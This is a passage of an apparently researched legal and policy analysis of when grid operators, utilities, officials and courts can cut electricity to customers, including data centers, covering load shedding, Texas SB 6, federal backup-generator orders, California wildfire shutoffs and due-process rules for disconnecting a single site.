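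Entergy's control room passed the instruction on word for word. The distribution staff found that Entergy could not shed load in Slidell, because Cleco served it, and that their software for rotating outages did not have 500 megawatts of feeders available. The transmission staff then opened breakers on high-voltage lines instead, which cut power to large areas quickly but bypassed the ranking of critical customers. Only the first 75 megawatts had spared the priority sites Entergy had identified. In all, Entergy shed 458 megawatts.

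Entergy blamed the short notice and the lack of detail in MISO's instruction. Entergy was partly defending its own conduct, but the instruction it quotes named no substations, and MISO had usually named specific equipment in the past. The timing is also disputed. KMEZ 102.9 reported a letter in which MISO dated its directive to 4:02, but Entergy recorded no instruction to shed load until 4:20. If MISO knew at 4:02 that it needed load shedding, another 18 minutes of warning might have let Entergy find enough suitable feeders.

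Entergy took 33 minutes from the instruction to clear the overload, and MISO says NERC's standards allow 30. Entergy argues that this deadline did not apply to it because the standard for transmission operators refers to an "identified" limit, and MISO had created this one on the spot. No other reliability coordinator sets limits that way, according to a 2024 NERC review that Entergy quotes. If Entergy is right, it could not be fined for missing the deadline, but it still had to obey the instruction.

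Some customers had agreed to be cut off in return for lower rates, yet they kept their power while households lost it. Louisiana utility commissioner Eric Skrmetta asked why industrial customers were getting discounts if nobody interrupted them, BIZ Magazine reported. The contracts require notice, and Entergy had almost no time to give it. Entergy has since said it will call on these customers earlier, when forecasts show supply will be tight.

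### Why operators can act only to protect the grid

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act lets NERC write standards for "reliable operation". The Act defines this as running the bulk-power system within its physical limits so that a sudden disturbance or equipment failure does not cause instability or cascading blackouts. NERC's standards cannot give operators wider powers than that. Section 215 also leaves states free to regulate the safety and reliability of local service, as long as state rules don't conflict with the standards.

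This narrow purpose helps explain why operators need so little permission. Whether a line is about to overload is an engineering question, and waiting for a hearing could black out a region. MISO's control room operators have no expertise in judging whether a customer is using electricity for something dangerous, and no law requires MISO to make that judgment.

If MISO told Marlow Electric to disconnect the Ridge Road data center because of what its computers were doing, Marlow Electric could refuse, arguing that cutting off a paying customer for that reason would violate its tariff and its duty under state law to provide service. MISO could lawfully order the disconnection if sudden swings in the data center's demand were destabilizing the grid.

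Marlow Electric might not know which reason was the real one. In New Orleans, Entergy obeyed even though its own models showed no need to shed load, and the standards gave it no right to wait for proof. If MISO told Marlow Electric that the grid was in danger, the utility would probably disconnect Ridge Road before disputing the order. The data center would have to challenge the order afterward, using the control room's recordings and logs.

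## Cutting data centers and other large users first

Large sites with their own substations often keep power during rotating outages. Texas passed a law in 2025 to change that for new sites. The US Department of Energy and PJM have since tried other ways to disconnect data centers from the grid before households lose power. Most of these measures let a data center keep running on its own generators.

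### Texas Senate Bill 6

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), which Governor Greg Abbott signed that June, has a rule about backup generators and a rule about load shedding that cover different sites.

The backup rule applies to customers who ask for a new or expanded connection that would take a single site above a size threshold. The state's Public Utility Commission must set that threshold at 75 megawatts unless it finds that a lower one is necessary. These customers must tell their utility about any backup generators that cannot export power to the grid and can supply at least half the site's demand. In an emergency, the rule works like this:

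1. ERCOT sets a trigger point, before or during an energy emergency alert, at which it may warn these sites.
2. It uses up the reserves and demand reductions it can buy in the market, except those that steady the grid's frequency.
3. It may then direct the utility to require each site "to either deploy the customer’s on-site backup generating facilities or curtail load".

A site can choose between running its own generators and reducing its load, so a data center with enough generators does not have to stop computing. But the rule does not exempt sites from pollution limits, so a site whose air permit does not allow its diesel generators to run has to reduce its load.

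The load-shedding rule covers sites that take power at transmission voltage and connected after December 31, 2025, with no 75-megawatt threshold. Their utilities, including city utilities and cooperatives, must have a protocol for curtailing them during load shedding and must install any equipment this requires before connecting them. The rule exempts critical gas facilities, as well as industrial sites where losing power would create a dangerous or life-threatening condition. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* interprets the rule as covering every other transmission-voltage site connected after that date. The utility must consult the customer as far as feasible, but the customer has no right to start its generators instead of losing grid power.

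If the Ridge Road data center were in Texas and had connected in 2026, its 60 megawatts would fall below the backup rule's standard threshold. The load-shedding rule would still cover it because it has its own high-voltage substation. If Ridge Road had connected in 2024 and never expanded, neither rule would apply.

Under the law, ERCOT directs the utility and the utility deals with the site, though Utility Dive described the law as giving ERCOT the authority to disconnect data centers. The load-shedding rule takes effect only once load shedding is under way, and it does not rank large sites ahead of household feeders. A legislative analysis of the bill gave its purpose as requiring large loads to "share the load shed obligation" (Texas Legislature). The backup rule may well affect large sites first, since ERCOT can use it as soon as it runs out of market options.

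ERCOT must count reductions under the backup rule as load shedding when it adjusts market prices. Without that adjustment, an order to leave the grid would make demand look lower, and prices could fall just as supply ran short.

The law also lets the commission set conditions on arrangements in which a new large site would take power directly from an existing power plant, including requiring the site to reduce its load during certain events. In an early case in August 2026, the commissioners allowed one such arrangement but largely adopted the reliability conditions ERCOT had proposed, Utility Dive reported. Chris Talley, co-founder of the company GridTracker, said this kind of project "now essentially requires full backup capacity". The same month, Governor Abbott told the commission and ERCOT to audit all data centers before approving their connection to the grid, according to *Recent Developments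 in Texas Data Center Interconnections* (Soos, 2026).

### The federal orders on backup generators

On January 22, 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Energy Secretary Chris Wright wrote to grid operators about using customers' backup generators. His department estimated that more than 35,000 megawatts of backup generation was unused nationwide, according to the American Public Power Association. ERCOT asked for an emergency order two days later and received it that evening.

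The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* let ERCOT direct backup generators at data centers and other large industrial and commercial sites "to operate as a last resort". ERCOT could do this just before declaring the third and highest alert level, or during it. The order required the generators to run once ERCOT directed them to. The order exempted generators serving a critical need, such as those at hospitals, 911 call centers, waterworks, defense sites and gas pipelines.

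The order required data centers to start their generators and did not give them the option of stopping work instead. A data center that shut down its computers and left its diesels off would have given the grid the same relief, but it would not have complied with the order. The Department would have had little reason to punish it, though a cautious company would have wanted that in writing. Texas law expressly allows a choice between running generators and stopping work.

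Under ERCOT's *Notice of U.S. Department of Energy Section 202(c) Order Affecting Certain Customers* (2026), ERCOT would email the direction to each affected customer, who then had to move "promptly" to backup power. The Department had already given ERCOT the names of the data centers it considered subject to the order. Other businesses with at least 1 megawatt of backup could volunteer, and those that did would also have to comply.

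ERCOT told utilities that they did not have to act, even if a customer ignored the email. That customer would have risked a federal penalty but kept its grid power, unless ordinary load shedding cut it off. A customer that obeyed had no protection from load shedding either. Once ERCOT released the customers, the order authorized them to run their generators only for a reasonable time to wind down.

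PJM received a similar order on January 26, but it planned to work through utilities instead of writing to data centers itself. PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026) told data centers to discuss the order with the companies that supplied them. In a supply shortage, PJM would take these steps:

1. Declare the first alert level, normally a day ahead.
2. Declare the second level, call on customers who had agreed to reduce demand, and ask the public to save power.
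3. Bring in all remaining generation.
4. Warn transmission owners that it might need backup generators.
5. Tell the transmission owners how much relief it needed, so that they and the local utilities could have sites switch over.
6. Declare the third level and warn of load shedding.

Once the transmission owners reported that they had tried to reach the data centers, PJM would move to the last step without waiting to see whether the data centers had complied.

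#### PJM's requests for a power to disconnect

A backup system usually starts automatically when utility power is lost, so a utility can move a data center onto its generators by opening the breakers, without waiting for anyone at the site to act. In May 2026, with a heat wave coming and about 40,400 megawatts of generation out of service, PJM wrote in its *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026) that the order "should expressly allow" transmission owners and distribution companies to disconnect data centers to move them onto backup power.

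The Secretary issued an order the next day without that express permission. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) let PJM call on those companies "to implement this order as needed", but its operative paragraphs did not mention disconnection. On June 27 PJM requested another order, this time covering sites of at least 50 megawatts. PJM's members had just approved a procedure for bringing backup generators online within 15 minutes. The Department issued an order and extended it on July 3 using the same "as needed" phrase.

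A utility that opened the breakers against a data center's wishes would have less certain legal protection than one that passed on the direction to start generators. It could argue that opening a breaker is one way to implement an order to run generators, but section 202(c) mentions generation and not disconnection, and the Department did not use the explicit disconnection wording available to it.

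#### Whether anyone used the authority

Neither ERCOT nor PJM asked data centers to start their generators during the January storm or immediately after it, according to Bisnow's *US Lets Grids Tap Data Centers for Power*. Conditions during the evening peak on July 2 "nearly compelled" PJM to use the authority, according to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026). PJM received the authority again for a week in mid-July and for several days in October, but does not appear to have used it then either.

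Backup generators ran in Florida in February 2026, according to the American Public Power Association. Orlando's city utility had an order covering 55 megawatts of backup generators, and the Department of Energy later wrote in *Order No. 202-26-26* (2026) that the utility "leveraged" its emergency orders to meet demand. This is evidence that backup generators helped in a real emergency, but not that a grid operator ordered an unwilling data center off the grid.

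### PJM's attempt at a permanent rule

The federal orders last for days, so PJM has to ask again for each storm or heat wave. In the summer of 2026 it proposed a standing arrangement. Its latest capacity auction, which buys commitments to supply power in a future year, had fallen 6,831 megawatts short, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). Under the proposal, a large new site could connect without bringing new capacity to match its demand if it agreed to let its power be curtailed as an emergency approached, T&D World reported.

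PJM left it to the states and utilities to disconnect these sites, and did not claim that it could do so itself. In October, FERC rejected the plan for intruding on state authority but approved a registry of sites with demand of 50 megawatts or more. Utilities will report where each site is, how quickly its demand will grow and where its capacity comes from. The registry will help PJM estimate how much relief a group of sites could provide, but does not give it authority to demand that relief. For now, PJM cannot choose to disconnect big new users before homes, hospitals or schools, according to Fox 32 Chicago.

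PJM can still ask the Secretary for an order in an emergency, and its new procedure for backup generators remains in place for the next one. Such an order gives PJM more authority over data centers for a few days in a heat wave than its permanent rules do. However, the federal orders cover only sites with backup generators.

A state could fill the gap with a law like Texas's. FERC commissioner David Rosner wants states to write such rules, but he would allow the cuts only when reliability requires them and operators have already exhausted voluntary reductions.

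### Interruptible service

Utilities have long avoided the argument over cutting large users first by paying them to accept interruptions. Under an interruptible contract, a factory or data center agrees to reduce its demand when the utility asks, in return for a lower rate or a payment. The contract usually sets the notice period, the number of hours a year and the penalty for failing to reduce. Some customers reduce their demand themselves, while others let the utility do it by opening a switch.

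Senate Bill 6 requires ERCOT to create a program that pays sites of at least 75 megawatts to cut their demand in an emergency. ERCOT must give participating sites at least 24 hours' notice before an expected emergency. They must then stay off until the alert ends or ERCOT can safely let them return. A site cannot join if it already cuts its demand when wholesale prices rise, so ERCOT does not pay for reductions that would have happened anyway.

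FERC has ordered PJM to offer something similar to large sites connected directly to a power plant. Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) describes the options:

- A site waiting for new transmission lines can connect early if it accepts the risk of curtailment until the lines are ready.
- A site that needs 1,000 megawatts and gets 900 from the plant next door can buy firm service from the grid for only the other 100. It must have equipment that limits what it draws.
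- A site can also buy non-firm service, which PJM may interrupt, in place of firm service or alongside it.

In June 2026 FERC largely upheld these requirements, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026).

A contract gives the utility firmer authority than a disputed reading of an emergency statute, because the customer has agreed to the interruption. But the utility can interrupt service only as the contract allows. A required notice period can prevent it from cutting power in time in a sudden emergency, as happened in New Orleans in May 2025. If the contract allows interruptions only for a shortage, the utility cannot use it to cut off a data center for another reason.

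### The industry's objections

Data center companies often promise their customers 99.999 percent availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. An evening without power would far exceed that limit. Supporters of the new rules reply that the promise covers only whether the computers work, so a site that switches smoothly to its generators can still keep it. This reply is persuasive only for sites with full backup. The harm also depends on the work being interrupted. A company training an AI model can usually pause and resume from a saved copy, while a company processing payments cannot.

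The industry also objects that one instruction cannot suit every site. Some data centers can run entirely on diesel for days, others back up only their cooling and networks, and many cryptocurrency mines have no generators at all. Air permits often restrict how long diesels may run when grid power is available. Texas addresses some of these problems by collecting information about generators in advance and letting a site reduce its load instead of running them. The federal orders relax some pollution limits but are less flexible about what the site must do.

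Switching many sites off the grid at once can also be dangerous. In July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia caused data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts to switch to backup power almost simultaneously, and operators had to act quickly to keep voltage from rising too far. This risk is a good reason to stagger shutdown instructions but only a weak reason to withhold them.

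Companies may also build elsewhere if a state can cut off their power, but there is little evidence of this in Texas so far. By late 2025, after the law passed, large sites had asked ERCOT to connect more than 200,000 megawatts, over twice the region's record demand. Many of those projects will never be built, so the requests show interest more than investment. Companies also have reason to expect few interruptions, since ERCOT has ordered systemwide rotating outages only three times this century, in 2006, 2011 and 2021. The cost of full backup may matter more to them than the risk of an occasional cut.

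### A 300-megawatt site moves to diesel

Suppose a data center draws 300 megawatts from the grid and has enough diesel generators to replace all of it. When supply runs short, the grid operator directs the site to use its backup. Batteries power the computers for the few minutes the generators need to start and take over, so every computer keeps running. The grid then has 300 fewer megawatts to supply, about as much as Marlow Electric's other customers use combined.

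The result changes if the site has less backup:

| Backup generation (MW) | Grid demand after the generators start (MW) | Grid demand after the utility opens its breakers (MW) | Power still available to the site (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 180 | 120 | 0 | 180 |
| None | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows what remains after the breakers open. With 180 megawatts of backup, the site's managers could drop their least important work and keep the rest running. Only the site with no backup stops completely, once any batteries run down.

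Fuel limits how long a data center can run on its own generators. At full output, 300 megawatts of diesel generation burns roughly 21,000 gallons an hour, so a day's supply is about half a million gallons. The site can run longer if two or three tanker trucks arrive every hour. In a shortage that lasts an evening, this limit doesn't matter to the grid operator, who only needs the site to stop drawing power from the grid, whether or not its computers stay on.

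To stop a data center's computers, an official would have to shut off its backup generators as well as its utility power. The federal backup orders would not help, because they require those generators to run.

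## Shutting off lines to prevent wildfires

Electric utilities in California sometimes shut off power in dry, windy weather so that a damaged line cannot start a wildfire. They do this even when electricity is plentiful and the wider grid is stable. These public safety power shutoffs are the main American example of deliberately cutting off customers because of a danger other than a power shortage. The utility decides when to shut off power, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's investor-owned utilities, can review the decision afterward.

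### A power inferred from a duty to be safe

In October 2007, strong, dry winds known as Santa Anas spread dozens of fires across Southern California. The fires killed 17 people and burned 780 square miles, and power lines reportedly started several of the worst, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Granting Petition to Modify Decision 09-09-030 and Adopting Fire Safety Requirements* (2012). San Diego Gas & Electric then asked the commission to approve a plan for shutting off lines whenever the wind reached certain speeds, such as a sustained 35 miles an hour.

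The CPUC rejected the company's shutoff plan in September 2009, finding that the company had not shown that the plan would prevent more wildfires than it caused, or that its benefits outweighed its harms. People without power use candles, camp stoves and portable generators, which can start fires, and a wildfire is more dangerous where the power is already off. But the same decision held that the company needed no approval to shut off power in an emergency when public safety required it, because state law already gave the company that authority.

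The commission found the authority to shut off lines in two sections of the Public Utilities Code. Section 451 requires every utility to provide the service and equipment "necessary to promote the safety, health, comfort, and convenience" of its customers, its employees and the public. Section 399.2(a) requires each electric company to operate its distribution grid safely and makes it responsible for "service turnons and turnoffs", subject to the commission's authority. Neither section mentions wildfires, but the commission reasoned that a company with a duty to operate safely must turn its lines off when leaving them on would be too dangerous.

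Section 399.2(a) expressly mentions turnoffs, so that inference is easier to defend than the claim that section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act implies a power to order disconnections. In 2023, the California Supreme Court repeated the commission's interpretation as background in a case about whether customers can sue over a shutoff.

The 2012 decision set out how the CPUC would judge San Diego Gas & Electric's shutoffs. *Resolution ESRB-8* (2018) extended those rules to the state's other investor-owned electric utilities, and CPUC decisions in 2019, 2020 and 2021 added detail. City utilities, such as the one in Los Angeles, set their own policies.

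### Deciding whether to shut off power

No wind speed automatically permits or requires a shutoff. In the 2012 case, San Diego Gas & Electric said it had designed most of its lines to withstand gusts of 56 miles an hour. Two of the commission's divisions argued that state construction rules required the lines to withstand 91, and that the company should not shut off power below that speed. The company estimated that between 30 and 68 of every million of its stronger wooden poles would fail at 60 miles an hour, and between about 2,700 and 9,800 at 90. The commission thought these figures probably overstated the risk but refused to set a minimum speed, because a real danger could arise below 91.

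The utility must examine the particular lines and the land beneath them, and consider the age and condition of the poles, the wind, the humidity and how dry the vegetation is. It must reasonably believe there is an "imminent and significant risk" that wind will bring lines down onto dry vegetation, or that vegetation will seriously damage its equipment, during extreme fire danger. Utilities must publish the thresholds they use but may depart from them when conditions on the ground differ.

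A shutoff must also be a last resort. One alternative is to make the line's protective relays more sensitive, so they cut the power within milliseconds of a fault. The utility can also disable its reclosers, devices that automatically restore power after a fault and can send current back into a fallen wire. According to the 2012 decision, these measures might have prevented the Witch Fire, one of the most destructive of 2007.

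Even if the alternatives are inadequate, the utility must weigh the fire risk against the harm of an outage. In a hypothetical case, a utility estimates a 1-in-500 chance that its lines will start a fire causing $2 billion in damage, an expected loss of $4 million. Preventing the fire would require cutting power to 20,000 customers for two days. If the outage costs each customer $100 a day, the total is also $4 million. A slightly different estimate of either loss would change which is larger, and neither figure includes deaths. The commission requires utilities to explain how they weighed the harms but gives them no formula.

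The utility's finances can also affect its judgment. It may have to pay for a fire its lines start, while its customers bear most of the losses from an outage. The commission has tried to correct this by putting the burden of proof on the utility. It also said that San Diego Gas & Electric's tariff would protect the company from liability for a shutoff only if the shutoff was reasonable.

### Warnings, restoration and the report

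CPUC's *Staff's Unofficial Compendium of Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Guidelines and Rules* (2022) gives this timetable for warnings, which utilities should follow whenever possible:

| When | Whom the utility notifies |
|---|---|
| 48–72 hours before | Emergency services, water and communications companies, and other public safety partners |
| 24–48 hours before | All other affected customers |
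| 1–4 hours before, if possible | All affected customers |
| When the shutoff begins | All affected customers |
| Just before power returns, and again once it has | All affected customers |
| Within two hours of canceling a shutoff | Everyone it had warned |

Utilities must make extra efforts to reach people who depend on electricity for medical reasons, many of whom are enrolled in a discount program called Medical Baseline. Outreach to people with disabilities and other special needs can include in-person visits. Utilities also open resource centers where people can charge medical devices. The centers are normally open from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m., so someone who needs a breathing machine at night has to find power elsewhere.

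Hospitals, waterworks and other critical sites get help assessing their need for backup power, and sometimes a generator, but they have no right to stay connected. Utilities try to spare a hospital's feeder during load shedding. This doesn't work in a windstorm if that feeder is the one likely to start a fire. Public safety partners may ask the utility to delay a shutoff, but the utility decides whether to do so.

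Once the dangerous weather has passed, crews must inspect the lines before restoring power, because the wind may have blown a branch onto a line while it was off. The utility must restore power within 24 hours unless doing so would be unsafe.

The utility must notify the commission's safety division within 12 hours of a shutoff and send it a report within 10 business days after power returns. The report explains the decision and describes the alternatives, the warnings and any wind damage that crews found. The damage is evidence of what might have happened if the power had stayed on, but it doesn't prove that the shutoff prevented a fire, because most equipment failures don't start one.

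The commission has examined warnings more closely than decisions to cut power. As of June 2021, it had never reviewed whether a utility's decision to call a shutoff was reasonable, though it said it could do so at any time.

### PG&E's shutoffs in October 2019

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves much of Northern and Central California, had good reason to worry that its power lines could cause wildfires. In November 2018, one of its transmission lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people.

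On October 9, 2019, PG&E began a shutoff that affected about 729,000 customer accounts in 35 counties and lasted until October 12. A second shutoff, from October 23 to 25, affected about 177,000 accounts. The third lasted from October 26 to November 1 and at one point affected about 975,000 accounts in 38 counties, according to the CPUC's *Presiding Officer's Decision on Alleged Violations of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2021). An account can cover a whole household, so more people lost power than the account totals show. Many customers had no electricity for nearly a week.

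PG&E had told customers to check its website for information, but the site was down or not working properly for much of the first shutoff. Some of its outage maps were wrong, and several local governments could not get the data they needed from its secure portals. PG&E also failed to give advance warning to about 50,000 customers and about 1,100 Medical Baseline customers. The Associated Press found that only a handful of PG&E's emergency staff had been trained in California's standard disaster procedures before the shutoffs, KPBS reported.

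PG&E argued that utilities "should not be penalized for failing to achieve perfection". In May 2021 an administrative law judge set a penalty of $106.003 million, subject to appeal:

| Failure | Number | Penalty for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers not warned, first shutoff | 22,000 | $600 | $13.2 million |
| Customers not warned, later shutoffs | 28,000 | $3,000 | $84 million |
| Medical Baseline customers not warned, first shutoff | 600 | $2,000 | $1.2 million |
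| Medical Baseline customers not warned, later shutoffs | 520 | $10,000 | $5.2 million |
| Days of website failure | 4 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Days of inaccurate maps | 4 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Local governments unable to use the data portals | 4 | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| Website costs and lost sales | – | – | $1.503 million |

The judge set a higher penalty for missed warnings in the later shutoffs because PG&E already knew about the problem. PG&E had given customers $86 million in bill credits after pressure from Governor Gavin Newsom, and the judge subtracted this from the penalty. Shareholders had to pay the remaining $20 million, mostly as further bill credits.

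None of the penalty was for deciding to cut the power. The shutoffs also left some dangerous lines on. On October 23, a high-voltage line that PG&E had kept energized started the Kincade Fire, which burned about 120 square miles in Sonoma County.

In June 2021 the commission barred PG&E, San Diego Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison from charging customers to make up revenue lost during shutoffs. The order applies to each company until it shows it has improved at identifying and weighing the harm to the public. PG&E later agreed to pay $1.7 million for failing to promptly alert nearly 150,000 customers about shutoffs in 2021, according to NBC Bay Area's *PG&E fined $1.7 million over 2021 power shutoff lapses*.

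### Recent shutoffs in California and Colorado

PG&E's shutoffs affected more than 2 million customers in 2019 and about 18,000 in 2025, according to PG&E (2026), though the 2019 total appears to count some customers more than once. The company attributes the decline to better planning, equipment that lets it cut off smaller areas, and burying lines, but the weather also varies from year to year.

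On October 11, 2026, PG&E cut off about 10,400 customers. The next day it began warning people about another shutoff, then expected to affect about 30,000 customers, including roughly 2,000 on Medical Baseline, according to CBS News' *PG&E eyes another Northern California power shutoff after weekend PSPS*. By October 15 it had warned 90,000, the Associated Press' *Hot weather and winds raise California wildfire threat as power shutoffs start* reported. When a changing forecast expands the list this much, the people added last can have much less time to prepare.

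More than 68,300 PG&E customers had no power that afternoon, according to CBS News' *Nearly 70,000 PG&E customers lose power across California amid fire concerns*. The company called the shutoff one of its largest in years. Southern California Edison had cut off another 19,000 customers. Firefighting aircraft responded to a generator fire in the town of Arnold during the shutoff, an example of the risk the commission had identified in 2009.

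Some customers complained that the weather where they lived was calm. KTVU's *PG&E power shutoffs enter day 2, early restoration possible* quotes a resident of Moraga, near Oakland, who described "three whole days for wind, for a weather element that has not occurred". PG&E replied that a line serving a calm neighborhood may run through windy, fire-prone country miles away. That is a good reason to cut the power, but customers cannot easily check it.

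Southern California Edison said its shutoffs could happen more often and last longer in 2026. It had adopted a new formula for predicting fire risk and changed the wind speeds that trigger a shutoff, according to CBS News' *SoCal Edison says Public Safety Power Shutoffs "could happen more frequently"* (2026). The federal government had sued the company over the January 2025 Eaton Fire, which killed 19 people.

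Utilities in other western states have adopted the practice. In April 2024, Xcel Energy cut off about 55,000 customers in its first such shutoff in Colorado. Boulder's wastewater plant lost power with little warning and came close to spilling sewage. Xcel shut off power again in December 2025 to prevent fires. In Colorado, too, the utility decides when to cut the power.

### How far the precedent reaches

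The California shutoffs show that a utility can cut power to customers who have done nothing wrong in order to protect others. It can act on a forecast, before any line has fallen and without a hearing. Suppose Marlow Electric were in California and its line to the Ridge Road data center crossed a dry canyon. In a dangerous windstorm, the company could shut off the line even if Ridge Road objected. This would keep the line from starting a fire even if the data center kept running on its own generators.

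Marlow Electric would have a much weaker case for shutting off power if the line were safe but the data center's computers were dangerous. Section 451 is about the safety of the utility's own service and equipment, and section 399.2 is about running its grid. CPUC (2021) describes the shutoffs as a last resort against fires caused by a utility's infrastructure. The company could still argue that section 451 protects "the public" without specifying the source of the danger, and that section 399.2 puts the company in charge of turning service off.

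The commission also had a practical reason to leave the decision to the utility, which knows its own lines and can judge local conditions as they change. Marlow Electric has no comparable knowledge of what Ridge Road's computers are doing, so a court or regulator would have less reason to trust its judgment about them. Marlow would therefore be safer relying on a rule written for cutting off a dangerous customer.

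These decisions would give even less support to an official who wanted Ridge Road shut off. They recognize the utility's authority to shut off lines, but they don't authorize a mayor or governor to order a shutoff that the utility considers unnecessary.

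## Disconnecting a single customer

In return for a monopoly over its area, a utility has to serve everyone there on equal terms, and it needs a legally recognized reason to cut anyone off. Tennessee utilities, for example, must serve all the inhabitants of their city "without denial, except for good and sufficient cause", as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978). An official who wants one site disconnected can ask the utility to act on a reason in its tariff, or can seek an order from a judge, a governor or, in some cities, a mayor.

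### Reasons in the tariff

Most disconnections are for unpaid bills, and the customer gets a warning first. Under a typical clause, Metropolitan Edison, a private company in Pennsylvania, "reserved the right to discontinue its service on reasonable notice for nonpayment of bills", as Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote in a dissent reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison*.

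A warning period is useless in an emergency, so tariffs and state rules also let utilities act without notice on grounds such as these:

- a hazard, such as wiring that could start a fire (Texas allows disconnection for as long as a known dangerous condition lasts)
- tampering with the meter or stealing power
- interference with other customers' supply, although the utility often has to tell the customer to stop first
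- a request or order from a public authority

PG&E's Electric Rule 11 allows the company to end service at once if it decides that a customer's wiring or electrical equipment, or the use of either, is unsafe. The company may also do so if an agency that enforces laws on electrical equipment or electricity use notifies it in writing that the customer is breaking those laws.

The International Building Code, a model code that most states have adopted in some form, lets a building official authorize disconnecting a building's power in an emergency to remove an immediate hazard to life or property. The official has to notify the utility and, where possible, warn the owner and occupants first.

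These rules work well for a smoking transformer but are much less reliable if the danger comes from what a customer's machines are doing. Marlow Electric could argue that the servers at Ridge Road are electrical equipment and that running a dangerous program on them is an unsafe use. The data center would reply that a rule about wiring and equipment is meant to prevent shocks, fires and damage to the grid, and that an electrical inspector has no authority over software. The data center has the better argument. New York's rules for business customers are broader, because they cover an emergency that may threaten the health or safety of a person or the surrounding area, as well as a government order to disconnect.

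Most of these clauses only permit Marlow Electric to disconnect a customer, so an official usually can't use them to force the company to act. The company also has a reason to hesitate, because it may owe damages for a wrongful disconnection.

### Notice and a hearing

The Fourteenth Amendment bars states and cities from taking someone's property without due process, which normally means notice and some kind of hearing beforehand. Electricity service counts as property if state law lets the utility end it only for cause.

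The Supreme Court reached that conclusion in the Memphis case. Willie and Mary Craft had bought a house with two sets of gas and electric meters, and for about a year the city's utility sent them two bills a month. The utility cut off their service five times for nonpayment, although Mary Craft missed work to visit its offices and try to sort out the mistake. In its final notices, the utility told customers to pay or lose service, but not how to dispute a bill.

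The Court ruled 6–3 for the Crafts. A city utility must tell customers how to challenge a disconnection and, before cutting off service, let them present their case to an employee with the authority to correct an error. The meeting can be informal. The Court weighed the customer's interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden on the utility. The risk was significant, since 16 percent of the billing complaints that New York regulators investigated had ended in an adjustment for the customer.

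Private utilities usually have no constitutional duty to give customers notice and a hearing before disconnecting them. Metropolitan Edison cut off Catherine Jackson in October 1971, claiming that she had not paid and that someone had tampered with her meter. She sued, arguing that she should have had notice, a hearing and a chance to pay. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co.* (1974) that the company had not acted for the state. Pennsylvania regulated the company heavily and allowed the practice, but it had not ordered the disconnection. Customers of private utilities therefore depend mainly on state rules for notice and hearings.

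That analysis changes when an official orders a private utility to disconnect a customer. The majority in *Jackson* stressed that the state commission had not "put its own weight on the side of the proposed practice" by ordering it. If a governor orders Marlow Electric to cut off Ridge Road, the government has put its weight behind the disconnection, and the data center can demand due process from the government even though a private company opened the breakers.

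Two California cases about telephones show most clearly how much process a disconnection should get. In *Sokol v. Public Utilities Commission* (1966), a telephone company disconnected a customer because the police told it that he was using his phones for illegal gambling. The California Supreme Court held that the police must first show a magistrate probable cause, and that the customer must get a prompt chance to contest the decision. In *Goldin v. Public Utilities Commission* (1979), the court upheld a revised rule with those safeguards. The rule concerned crime, so it is less useful for disconnecting a customer whose activity is dangerous but legal.

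In a real emergency, the government can act before holding a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the US Supreme Court let a city seize and destroy food that inspectors thought was rotten, because the owner could sue afterward. An official relying on this exception should be able to explain why there was no time even to call the customer's lawyer.

### Orders from a judge

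The fastest court order is a temporary restraining order, which a judge can sign within hours. A state attorney general or city attorney would normally apply for one, though a neighbor who faces a special injury may also be able to. In federal court, Rule 65 allows a judge to act without hearing from the other side if a sworn statement gives specific facts showing that immediate and irreparable harm will occur before the other side can be heard. The applicant's lawyer must also describe any efforts to give notice, or explain why the court should not require it. An order issued this way lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period without the other side's consent. State rules are broadly similar.

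To keep the power off longer, the applicant needs a preliminary injunction, which requires notice to the other side. A federal judge will consider whether the applicant is likely to win the case, whether it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, which side would be hurt more, and whether the order is in the public interest.

All of this presupposes a lawsuit, and danger alone is not a legal claim. The usual claim is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety. California law lets city attorneys and district attorneys sue to abate, or end, a public nuisance. Judges are more cautious when the harm is only predicted, and they generally want it to be highly probable before they will stop a lawful business.

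A nuisance order usually requires the owner to stop the activity, but some statutes allow broader remedies. Chapter 125 of the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code covers places where people habitually commit certain crimes. If the owner of such a place violates an injunction, a judge can order the city to stop supplying utilities to the property and to prohibit any private utility that uses the city's streets from supplying it. This remedy could be used against a motel where drugs are habitually sold, but not against a data center whose work isn't one of the listed crimes.

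#### Making the utility help

Federal judges can sometimes order a company that has done nothing wrong to help enforce another order. They rely on the All Writs Act, which lets them issue writs "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977).

On March 19, 1976, a federal judge authorized the FBI to record the numbers dialed on two telephones at a New York address, after an agent swore that people there were running an illegal gambling business. The judge also ordered the telephone company to help, at the government's expense. The company gave the FBI some information but refused to lease the lines agents needed to install the equipment secretly. Agents searched the neighborhood for four days and found nowhere else to put it. The company asked the judge to withdraw that part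 of the order, lost, and provided the lines on April 9.

The Supreme Court upheld the order to assist by five votes to four. The judge had found probable cause to believe that criminals were using the company's own facilities. The work was easy, the company would be paid for it, and the surveillance could not succeed without the company's help. As a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public, the company had no substantial interest in refusing.

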